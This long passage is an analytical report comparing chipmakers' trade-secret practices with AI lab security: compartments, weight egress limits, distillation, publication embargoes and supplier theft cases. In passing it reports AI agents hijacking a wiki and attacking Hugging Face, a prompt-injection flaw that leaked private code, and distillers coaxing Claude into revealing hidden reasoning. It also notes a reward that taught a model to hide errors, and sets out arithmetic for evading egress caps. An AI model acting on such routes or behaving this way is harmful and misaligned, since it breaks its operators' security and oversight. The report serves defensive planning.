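The experts largely agreed on the measures at levels 1 and 2, and they strongly agreed that protecting methods requires compartments. They disagreed about measures that would seriously damage productivity, collaboration or a company's culture. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat called for strong security and that such security would do this damage, but they differed over whether protecting a particular company's secrets justified it.

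Experts' views on physical security depended partly on their backgrounds. Some who had worked in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most who had worked in intelligence thought them essential for defending against a hostile state.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not measure how much work compartments would add, so the study can't settle the argument. That work probably grows quickly with the number of compartments, because any pair may need someone to write and approve summaries like Dr. Chen's. Five compartments form ten pairs, and ten form 45.

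A reasonable compromise would be to apply level 2 to all of a lab's methods and reserve level 3 for those with the highest grade in its register. A few researchers could have access to several compartments, as integration engineers do in a fab, and spend part of their time looking for clashes that the separate teams would miss. Spies would most want to recruit these researchers, so the lab should keep the group small and watch its access logs closely.

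Compartmentalizing methods does little to protect model weights, which need the network controls described in the next section. But a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. The RAND researchers therefore treat protecting the weights as the first step, to which a lab then adds rules for methods.

### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI has tried something like level 3 on some projects. It had reason to worry about internal discussions, because in early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where staff discussed the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The hacker does not seem to have obtained any algorithms or training data.

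McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI began restricting access to projects in the summer of 2024 and tightened the restrictions after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. Under this practice, which OpenAI calls "information tenting", employees can open only projects they are cleared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. During work on o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider investment in security and denied that any particular incident had prompted them.

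These accounts, and the complaints about the tents, all rely on one *Financial Times* article with unnamed sources. The tents slowed development and made it harder to work with other teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). One person said that "you either had everything or nothing", but that OpenAI later began giving more people access to only the particular things they needed.

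You would expect that complaint when a compartment is too big. If a whole project is one compartment, a researcher who needs a single result must either get access to the entire project or go without. If the lab divides the project into smaller entries, as the previous section suggested for the register, it can share only the entry the researcher needs. OpenAI seems to have moved in that direction, though nobody has published figures on whether the work sped up again.

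Newer reporting suggests that the tents covered only part of the company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one shared repository, and that anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, November 2026). OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on Slack, a chat service.

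OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor the critical details of its models. Both sides may be right, because a company can restrict access to its most important project while leaving years of ordinary code open to every engineer, and some of that code may contain valuable tricks. In RAND's terms, OpenAI would then be near level 3 for a few projects and nearer level 1 for the shared repository.

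Catching up on security can also take engineers away from other work. One person told Reuters that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. This is one former employee's opinion, but AsiaOne reported that some staff got the same impression from talks with management.

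### AI assistants that can read everything

The size and complexity of the shared repository may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much code. A lab's own assistants can do the same for an employee and may bypass compartments without anyone intending it.

Many of these assistants rely on an index of the company's code and documents. Software builds the index, often using an account that can read nearly all of them. When an employee asks a question, a search program adds relevant passages from the index to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. If the software doesn't check whether the employee may read those passages, the answer can include material from a repository the employee can't open.

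Dr. Chen's case would end differently if FrontierOrg had such an assistant. At level 3 she might ask it why a training run was cheaper than expected, and it might quote the settings from ALPINE. She wouldn't have broken any rule, and the log of transfers between compartments might not record the disclosure.

The RAND researchers include leaks through coding assistants among their 44 routes, and security staff at frontier labs told them they were worried about such leaks. An outsider can also exploit an assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. Attackers could extract source code and passwords from other people's private repositories through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read.

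A case at OpenAI shows how much employees can apparently find with such tools. In October 2026, US agents arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had used an AI search tool for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The information concerned travel rather than training methods, and a court has yet to decide the case.

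Slack matters as much as code because researchers explain their ideas there. OpenAI's staff use it constantly, and its engineers have worked on giving ChatGPT access to their Slack messages and files, according to Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* reports that the company's security team already has a version with access to internal documents, Slack and email. When a news article contains inside information, the team gives the system the article's text, and it suggests which files or channels the information came from and who could see them. The system may well help catch leakers, but an intruder who got into it could search much of the company's information at once.

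Traditional fab practice offers no close precedent for a system that can combine facts from many documents into one answer. An engineer who wanted another group's settings had to open a particular document, and the filing system could deny access to it. The nearest equivalent is the language model that TSMC recently trained on award-winning register entries, so chipmakers are starting to face the same problem.

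Labs can fix part of this by having the search program check the employee's permissions each time and pass on only the passages that the employee could already open. Training is a harder problem. If engineers train an assistant on the whole codebase, some of the secrets end up in its weights, and checking permissions when someone asks a question can't remove them. RAND's level 2 includes control over which methods a company uses as training data, which would help. Level 4 bans coding assistants that send code to an outside vendor, but the ban doesn't cover an assistant that the lab built itself and gave access to everything.

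A lab could therefore train a general assistant only on material open to all staff, and keep a separate index for each sensitive compartment. It should also limit which compartments each experiment-running agent can access, since an agent with access to the data, architecture and training compartments can access as much information as the best-informed researcher. Unlike a researcher, the agent can answer thousands of questions a day from anyone who gains access to its account.

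### Publishing the result and keeping the recipe

Chipmakers publish some of their research despite their secrecy. At the 2025 International Electron Devices Meeting, a leading conference on chip technology, TSMC presented a new kind of magnetic memory with cells that were 48% smaller and needed 25% less current to switch. At the same meeting, it reported how well thin films of aluminium nitride carry heat away from stacked chips. It also published a design for an AI processor in *Nature* that year.

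Competitors can learn from these results what a device can do and something about how it is built, but not how to mass-produce it. The annual report is much vaguer about the 2nm process, which went into mass production in 2025. It mentions work on areas such as yield (the share of chips that come out usable) and reliability, but gives no comparable figures. TSMC seems to be most open about technology that is still some way from its main products.

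A lab can copy this by publishing a model's test scores and keeping the training method secret, as most big labs already do to some extent. But AI research papers usually explain the method because readers want to reproduce the result, and a short explanation may be all a competitor needs. Even the scores can help a rival by showing that an approach is worth trying. A chipmaker can reveal more because its competitors would still need years of practice in a fab.

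In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for strategically sensitive papers on generative AI (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The rules made it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques and work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said at the time that it was still committed to publishing and that its teams would still be able to contribute to wider research.

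Six months is a substantial delay in this field. At the historical rate of improvement, the computing power needed for a given result falls by about 40% in that time. Many methods contribute to that improvement, so delaying a single paper protects only a small part of it. A fixed period also suits some methods poorly, because some are worth keeping secret for much longer than others. Reviewing each paper against its entry in the register would let a lab release some work at once and hold other work for longer. No embargo protects model weights or an idea that outsiders can see in the product.

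### Did the embargo cost DeepMind staff?

Tom Hurd, the founder of the data company Zeki, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring got worse at the same time as it tightened its publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who care about research. This is plausible because academics build their careers on papers, and a lab that hires from universities is asking them to give up a freedom to publish that fab engineers never expected to have.

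The evidence for it is weak. The figures Nolan reports compare 2022 or 2023 with 2026, so they don't show whether the decline began before or after the new rules. Five current and former employees gave other reasons for the recent departures, including large offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public. One former engineer complained that DeepMind had changed, but the complaint was about having to build products. And 14% of those who left in the past year went to OpenAI, which has secrecy rules of its own.

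A better test would compare researchers whose papers DeepMind held back with colleagues in the same field whose papers it released. If the first group left much more often, the embargo would be a likely cause. Strict publication rules will probably deter some candidates, but it isn't yet clear that they explain DeepMind's losses.

### When secrecy hides safety problems

Rules that keep training methods from competitors can also hide dangerous faults from the public. DeepMind's reported restrictions on work that exposes product weaknesses are a concern because such work may be safety research. Outsiders also can't count on a lab to disclose bad news voluntarily. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki site in 2026, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026).

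Staff who take such information outside the company may lose their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers and told CBS News that they had violated its policies and broken trust (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* that they had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety group. Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that the case raised questions about oversight and independent testing. How far it supports the objection depends on what the researchers shared. Evidence of a danger that OpenAI was ignoring would be a much stronger reason to speak out than a training method, which would be an ordinary trade secret.

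Defenders of secrecy can reply that it sometimes makes people safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap, and that small groups could use them to make freely available models more dangerous. They take no side on which methods labs should share, calling the question highly contested. The safety argument works for a method with an obvious harmful use, but it is much less convincing for a finding that a model already in public use behaves badly.

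A lab can also let outsiders investigate without publishing everything. After a group of OpenAI's agents launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page account. It also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune (2026). That is far more than a chipmaker would normally reveal about a fault in its process. But OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, and a company that chooses the dates can avoid awkward questions about what it knew earlier.

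A lab can publish most safety findings without revealing how it trained the model. It can report what the model did, how often and under what conditions. This is harder when a training method caused the problem, because other labs may need to know about the method to avoid repeating the mistake. Even then, a warning such as "this kind of reward made the model hide its errors" may be enough without the exact settings.

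A six-month embargo is too long for safety findings. By the time the paper appears, the lab may have replaced the model, and the people who used it will have had no warning. Labs would do better to send safety findings through a separate review with a deadline of a few weeks, run by someone who is not responsible for selling the model. The reviewer could remove the details of a method but would have to give a written reason for withholding the finding itself.

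Compartments can also stop a lab's own safety staff from seeing a problem. A researcher who tests a finished model for deception may need to know what the training team rewarded, but under strict rules that information could be in a compartment the researcher has never heard of. Every access list should therefore include at least one safety reviewer. RAND's level 2 also includes protected channels for whistleblowers, which matter more when fewer people can notice a problem.

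## Stopping weights from being copied

Compartmentalizing information does little to protect model weights. The chip industry's experience helps a lab least with this problem, because chipmakers are partly protected by how long a stolen recipe takes to use. Even a company with its own fab may need years to reach a good yield from a stolen recipe, and by then the recipe's owner may have moved on to a newer process.

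A thief can use a stolen model the day they get it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that, besides the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the file, and computers to run the model. Running it is estimated to cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million.

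Once a model's weights leak, the owner can't get them back, because every copy is as good as the original. By early 2024, RAND had counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about language models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### How long a copy takes to leave

Model weights are awkward to steal because they are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time a thief needs to send it out is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection.

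| What leaves the network | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with one trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| A note describing a training method | 10 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.08 seconds |

An egress limit, which caps or blocks the data that can leave a protected network, takes advantage of the large size of model weights. Lowering the cap from a gigabit to a megabit per second extends the time needed to copy them out from an evening to three months, giving the security team longer to notice. The same cap delays a short note describing a training method by less than a tenth of a second, so egress limits protect weights but not training methods. They also wouldn't protect a chipmaker's process recipe that fits on 12 pages, so a lab can't expect to find a ready-made version in a fab.

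The theft could also take less than 93 days. A thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte each would lose some of the model's quality but finish in 46 days. If the lab capped each connection but not the total, a thief who controlled 100 machines could send a different part of the file from each and finish in about 22 hours.

Paying customers are a bigger difficulty, since a lab that sells access to a model has to send them its answers. If a data centre produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, the text alone needs 32 megabits per second. A thief who managed to disguise the weights as answers could copy them out at that rate in less than three days.

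The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The effect probably depends on what the machines are used for. A tight cap would barely disrupt a cluster that researchers use for training, which has little reason to send much data outside, but it could disrupt one that serves customers, because that cluster sends data out all day.

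### Where the security levels come from

The previous section's five security levels for training methods are adapted from five that RAND drew up for weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

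The researchers generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it was meant to stop. For example, they put multi-person approval at level 3, which is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. Higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. Level 3 requires two layers, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight.

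### Five controls, in order

A lab can introduce the main controls in roughly the order below, which starts with the cheapest. The comparisons with fabs are inferences.

| Control | RAND's level | Closest practice in a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Count the copies and delete those nobody needs | 2 | Logging who opens and prints recipe documents |
| Keep weights off laptops | 2 | Restrictions on phones, cameras and storage devices |
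| Limit egress | 4, enforced by hardware | Alerts about bulk copying |
| Require two people for access | 3 | No well-documented equivalent |
| Encrypt weights in use | 4 | Loosely, machines that store settings so that technicians don't need to see them |

The inventory of copies comes first because a thief who finds one forgotten copy on a badly protected server can avoid the protections on all the others. According to RAND, many other protections depend on first gathering the weights onto a few monitored systems.

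The lab should also reduce the number of people who can read the file. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless this number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A lab can avoid much of this disagreement by giving researchers a program that runs the model or trains it further but has no command for reading out the weights. Most researchers need to do only those things, and few need the file itself. In October 2024, the published plans behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, included research tools without direct access to the weights and fake weight files that would reveal an intruder who opened them (Anthropic, 2023).

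A fab manager would find the rule about laptops the most familiar, because a phone or memory stick can carry a recipe out of the building. Device restrictions should protect weights better than they protect recipes. The Samsung researcher in the DRAM case allegedly got around them by writing by hand, but writing down a trillion numbers at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. A fingernail-sized memory card can hold a terabyte, however, and egress limits don't apply to a card in someone's pocket. At level 4, RAND would therefore ban devices near the machines that store the weights.

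Egress limits come third because the lab has to know where the weights are before it can decide which connections to cap. They also give early warning. If a training cluster normally sends out a few gigabytes a day and suddenly sends fifty, the security team has a reason to investigate, even if the traffic is within the cap.

If a second employee has to approve every request for access to the weights, one stolen password or one bribed engineer isn't enough to steal them. This only works if the second person pays attention, and someone who receives 40 requests a day will probably approve them out of habit. That is another reason to move ordinary research onto the restricted tools. Anyone who can change the code of a program with permanent access to the weights can also reach them indirectly, so Anthropic planned to combine approval by several people with compulsory review of production code.

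Encrypting weights in use is the hardest of the five. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read them from memory. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't open. The processor receives the key only after a separate server verifies that the hardware is genuine and the software is approved. If someone has altered the software, the check fails and the weights stay encrypted.

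RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that labs should adopt confidential computing next, although the technology was not ready for production when RAND's report came out in mid-2024. It is most useful on machines that belong to someone else, such as a cloud firm. It doesn't help if the software approved to use the weights has a flaw that lets them out.

### What the labs say they have

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for protecting weights. It described many of them, including two-person approval, as established good practice elsewhere, but considered its "preliminary" egress limits more specific to weights. It hoped eventually to set these limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. Work on the limits was also useful because it required Anthropic's staff to find out what data was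 leaving the company and why.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls, including limits on outbound data and approval by a second employee. Only company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights, and employees' devices can run only approved software. Cloud settings prevent anyone from saving weights outside the protected area. People with privileged accounts must prove their identity again every hour. The system also refuses sensitive requests from unapproved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen login on their own computer.

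The list therefore covers egress limits and two-person access, and does much to keep weights off laptops. It doesn't include confidential computing or an inventory of copies, but Anthropic may have either among its other controls.

Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. The company does not expect to stop state programmes that target it specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders". The last category is broader than it sounds, because Anthropic defines it in a footnote as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access.

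For a chipmaker, that would mean excluding the engineers who work with the recipe, which would have included the Samsung researcher. Anthropic's rule requiring a second approver should still make theft by such a person harder, but the company doesn't claim that its defences would stop it. Until May 2025, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion that month, as it was bringing the new protections into force.

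Under RAND's definitions, Anthropic's stated protection falls short of level 3, which covers insiders, although its egress limits resemble a level 4 measure. Its 2026 policy recommends stronger protection for the industry as a whole. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy names RAND's level 4 and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

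Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, notes that it again lists ten controls but redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic also stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop the most capable state attackers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's own controls cannot make the weights safer than they are at the cloud firms that hold copies.

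The *Financial Times* article about OpenAI's information tents also reported that the company keeps some proprietary technology on computers with no internet connection and blocks unapproved outside connections. If that is right, OpenAI has a stricter kind of egress control for at least part of its work. But these descriptions don't show how well the controls would withstand a serious attack.

### Distillation is a leak through the product

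All of these measures protect the file that holds the weights, but distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, requires only the other model's answers. It has ordinary uses, such as making cheaper versions of a lab's own large models. But a competitor that distils a lab's model without permission copies some of the model's abilities through the product the lab sells.

Egress limits do little to stop distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they bring a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills. If each transcript were 50 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would total half a gigabyte, which would take just over an hour to send at one megabit per second. The transfer would look like customer traffic because the attacker would be using the service as a customer.

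The chip industry's closest equivalent to training on a rival model's answers is taking apart a rival's chip. Chipmakers can tolerate this because a chip shows few of the steps used to make it. A model's answers are more useful to a competitor because they are worked examples of the skill it wants, and it can train on them without understanding how the original lab produced that skill. Unlike a chipmaker, however, a lab can see the questions coming in and close the competitor's account.

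Closing accounts probably isn't enough. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

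Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

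These total about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February figure, although the periods differ and Anthropic may have improved at detecting them. Two more companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' conversations.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but it has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with them and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Distillation also happens outside China. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models (Tishler, 2026, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*). OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, and in February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found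 ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

### Hiding the model's reasoning

Someone distilling a model gets more from its written reasoning than from its final answer, just as a chipmaker would learn more from a rival's recipe than from the finished chip. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of the reasoning, together with a coded reference that lets the model look up the original later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the references, opening new sessions and getting Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

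Anthropic has also started to paraphrase some of the text that its Fable 5 model writes between steps of a task. To test these defences, its researchers trained other models on transcripts from the live service. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but that the results for biology were mixed. It describes the protection as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion.

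Detection is getting harder too. In February, Anthropic said it could recognise distillation by huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. By the summer, Moonshot was secretly passing its own customers' questions to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and keeping at least some of the answers. Real people wrote those questions, so their content would look much like ordinary use.

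Banning accounts has mostly moved the traffic elsewhere. After Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, which had stronger safeguards, but then turned to an older Claude model and to another American lab. Because one lab's defences can push the problem onto a competitor, labs have good reason to share what they learn about these networks of accounts, as Anthropic says it does.

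### Is distillation legal?

U.S. law is unsettled on whether using a model's answers to build a competing model is trade secret misappropriation. Trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, and a company that pays for access to a model and studies its answers looks a lot like one that buys a chip and opens it. Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, sets out the opposing argument that the lab gave customers only controlled access to the model, and that its terms of service forbid them to use the answers to build a competing one. When Tishler wrote in May 2026, no court had published a decision directly on whether breaking those terms turns lawful study into misappropriation.

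The most useful precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting so many quotes by machine could be improper even though each one was public. It compared the scraping to photographing a secret from the air. Tishler thinks a court could easily reach the same view of distillation.

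The comparison is imperfect, though, because distillation doesn't copy the lab's weights. Someone who collected enough of Compulife's quotes had copied a good part of an existing database, but a distiller trains a different set of weights to behave similarly. The lab would therefore have to persuade a judge that the behaviour it sells to the public contains a secret.

A case may depend on how the defendant got access. False identities and stolen payment cards look much more like improper means than a subscription in the company's own name. Proof will also be difficult. A defendant can say that it used the answers only to check its own model, which is how Musk explained the practice, and the lab would then have to show that the defendant trained on them. A start-up that builds on a freely available model may not know that the model's makers distilled it from someone else's. A lab that sues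 for breach of contract doesn't have to prove that its answers contain a secret, but it can normally sue only those who accepted its terms.

### Whether delay is worth the cost

Sceptics argue that nobody can prevent copying for long, because a model in commercial use has to run on many machines and each one can be attacked. RAND wrote that defending an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state was not currently feasible with off-the-shelf products. Some of its experts said that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to such a state, although others thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against anyone.

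Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons: labs keep adding data centres of uneven security, AI is improving faster than defences are, and every obstacle to distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. If a state will get the weights anyway, making researchers wait for approvals slows the lab down with no benefit.

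Delaying a theft reduces what the thief gains. If the computing power needed to match a model keeps halving every eight months, the historical rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a theft that would save a rival $200 million on the day the model is finished would save $100 million eight months later and $50 million after sixteen months. These figures assume that the rival can keep up with the field's improvements in training methods, which is another reason to protect those methods.

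Delaying attackers also gives defenders time. When tests showed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model was much better at hacking than its predecessors, the company restricted it to invited users and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. As long as attackers don't have a comparable model, the invited users can find and repair flaws first.

The sceptics are probably right about a state that makes one lab's weights a top priority. But few thieves have that much money and patience. If controls stretch a theft from one evening to three months, a criminal group may well give up or get caught. Strict controls are most justified for a lab's newest weights, including those of unreleased models. As rivals catch up, the lab can relax the controls that slow its researchers most, unless the model still has a dangerous ability that no freely available model can match.

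## Binding suppliers, contractors and cloud providers

A lab that controls its own network and staff still has to share secrets with other companies. Cloud firms hold copies of its weights, and data-labelling firms read its instructions on what counts as a good answer. Chipmakers have a similar problem with the companies that build and repair their machines, and manage it with contracts, security rules and the prospect of future orders.

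### What chipmakers require of suppliers

A chipmaker can't hide its process completely from the companies that equip its fabs. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers, and its customers include TSMC, Samsung and Intel, according to Fortune (2025). To build an etching machine for a 2nm process, its engineers need some idea of what the machine has to cut and how precisely. A supplier like this therefore learns something about the processes of several competing chipmakers.

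The basic protection is a confidentiality agreement, which limits what a supplier may do with its customer's information. These agreements often bind both sides, because a toolmaker doesn't want a customer to show the toolmaker's designs to another toolmaker.

Chipmakers publish little about their rules for visiting engineers. Typical precautions are to keep phones and storage devices out of the fab, lend visitors a computer, and escort them to the machine they are servicing. The machine's log is harder to protect, because it may contain part of the recipe and the engineer may need it to diagnose a fault. The fab can remove the settings before releasing the log, or have the engineer read it on site.

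Security standards deal mostly with compromised equipment, and they don't stop a supplier's employee from asking an old colleague for a secret. In August 2018 a virus disrupted TSMC's production for about three days after the company connected a new machine with infected software to its network. In 2022 the industry association SEMI published E187, a security standard for fab equipment that covers operating systems, network connections, malware protection, and monitoring. A common standard saves suppliers from having to meet different requirements for each customer.

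Chipmakers can audit suppliers to check that they follow the rules, but they don't seem to publish the results, so outsiders can't judge how strict the audits are.

TSMC has also encouraged suppliers to set up registers like its own. In February 2022 two of them, Solar Applied Materials Technology and New Applied Materials, adopted the system. That June TSMC started an "alumni association" with five companies that had begun to build a register and four that were considering one. A supplier that has recorded its own secrets should find it easier to keep them separate from a customer's. TSMC presents the project as a public service, though, and aimed to add only three new companies a year.

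### The Tokyo Electron case

The best public test of these arrangements is a theft from TSMC by an employee of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit. The employee, Chen Li-ming, had been a yield engineer at TSMC before joining the supplier's marketing department. Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to use its etching machines for more steps of the 2nm process. Information about how the machines performed at TSMC would help Tokyo Electron improve them and win those orders.

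From August 2023, Chen Li-ming asked former colleagues for help. They opened internal files on their work laptops and Chen photographed the screens with a phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Press reports that 章 cites place some of this in a Starbucks in Hsinchu. Another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, who had no access to the relevant database, logged in with an unwitting colleague's account between May 2024 and June 2025, photographed secret material and sent it to Chen Li-ming.

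TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated and complained to prosecutors on 8 July 2025. In August the prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming and two TSMC engineers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). They charged the supplier in December. In January 2026 they added charges after finding more TSMC secrets in the supplier's cloud storage.

Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the two appeals from former TSMC employees, according to Taipei Times (2026).

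| Defendant | Part in the case | Sentence | Status at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Collected the secrets for the supplier | 10 years | Final |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Borrowed a colleague's login and sent photographs | 6 years | Final |
| Wu Ping-chun | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 3 years | Final; did not appeal |
| Ko Yi-ping | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 2 years | Final; did not appeal |
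| Lu Yi-yin, of Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Deleted the photographs | 10 months, suspended | Under appeal |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | Fine of NT$150 million (US$4.8 million), suspended | Final; did not appeal |

Wu and Ko confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness, which shortened their sentences. Chen Wei-chieh did neither in full, and had taken especially sensitive material. Bruyas (2026) reports in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* that the material concerned TSMC's 14-angstrom (1.4nm) process. Some newspapers wrote 14nm instead, probably because Taiwan's list of protected technologies has a category for processes below 14nm. The 14nm process is old, whereas TSMC does not plan to introduce the 14-angstrom one until 2028.

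The court suspended the company's fine for three years on condition that it pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year. The payment to TSMC is a condition of the suspension, not a separate award of damages. Tokyo Electron and its Taiwan unit had also reached a settlement with TSMC. The unit told Reuters in May that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*).

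According to Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026), Tokyo Electron said that the ruling found no "organizational involvement" and no "external leakage". TSMC told the court much the same, but said only that the secrets had gone no further than the Taiwan unit and its Japanese parent. That still leaves a risk for TSMC, because the parent also sells machines to TSMC's competitors Samsung and Intel.

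### Did corporate liability make a difference?

Taiwanese law lets a court fine a company when an employee steals trade secrets in the course of work, unless the company's representative did their utmost to prevent the crime. 章 notes that Taiwan's copyright and trademark laws have similar fines without this exemption. Industry groups wanted to narrow the law further, so that a company would be punished only if it knew of the theft, tolerated it and profited from it, but the legislature refused.

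Tokyo Electron Taiwan had rules against this kind of conduct. Prosecutors said the rules were only general warnings and that they had found no evidence of specific measures to enforce them. The court also found the company's supervision inadequate. It suspended the fine because the company had cooperated after the theft was discovered, settled with TSMC and taken concrete steps to prevent another theft.

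Courts have applied the rule to other companies too. In June 2025 the Hsinchu District Court fined the chip-testing company 宜特科技 NT$5 million over an employee's offence. The law firm TIPLO (2026) summarises a ruling about an employee who used another company's secrets in an internal presentation. The court found that the employer had not done its utmost because it had not taken the necessary precautions.

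Neither the contracts nor the threat of a fine prevented the theft from TSMC. Taiwan had made trade secret theft a crime in 2013, ten years before Chen Li-ming began collecting photographs. Heavier penalties for stealing core technologies took effect in December 2023, during the thefts.

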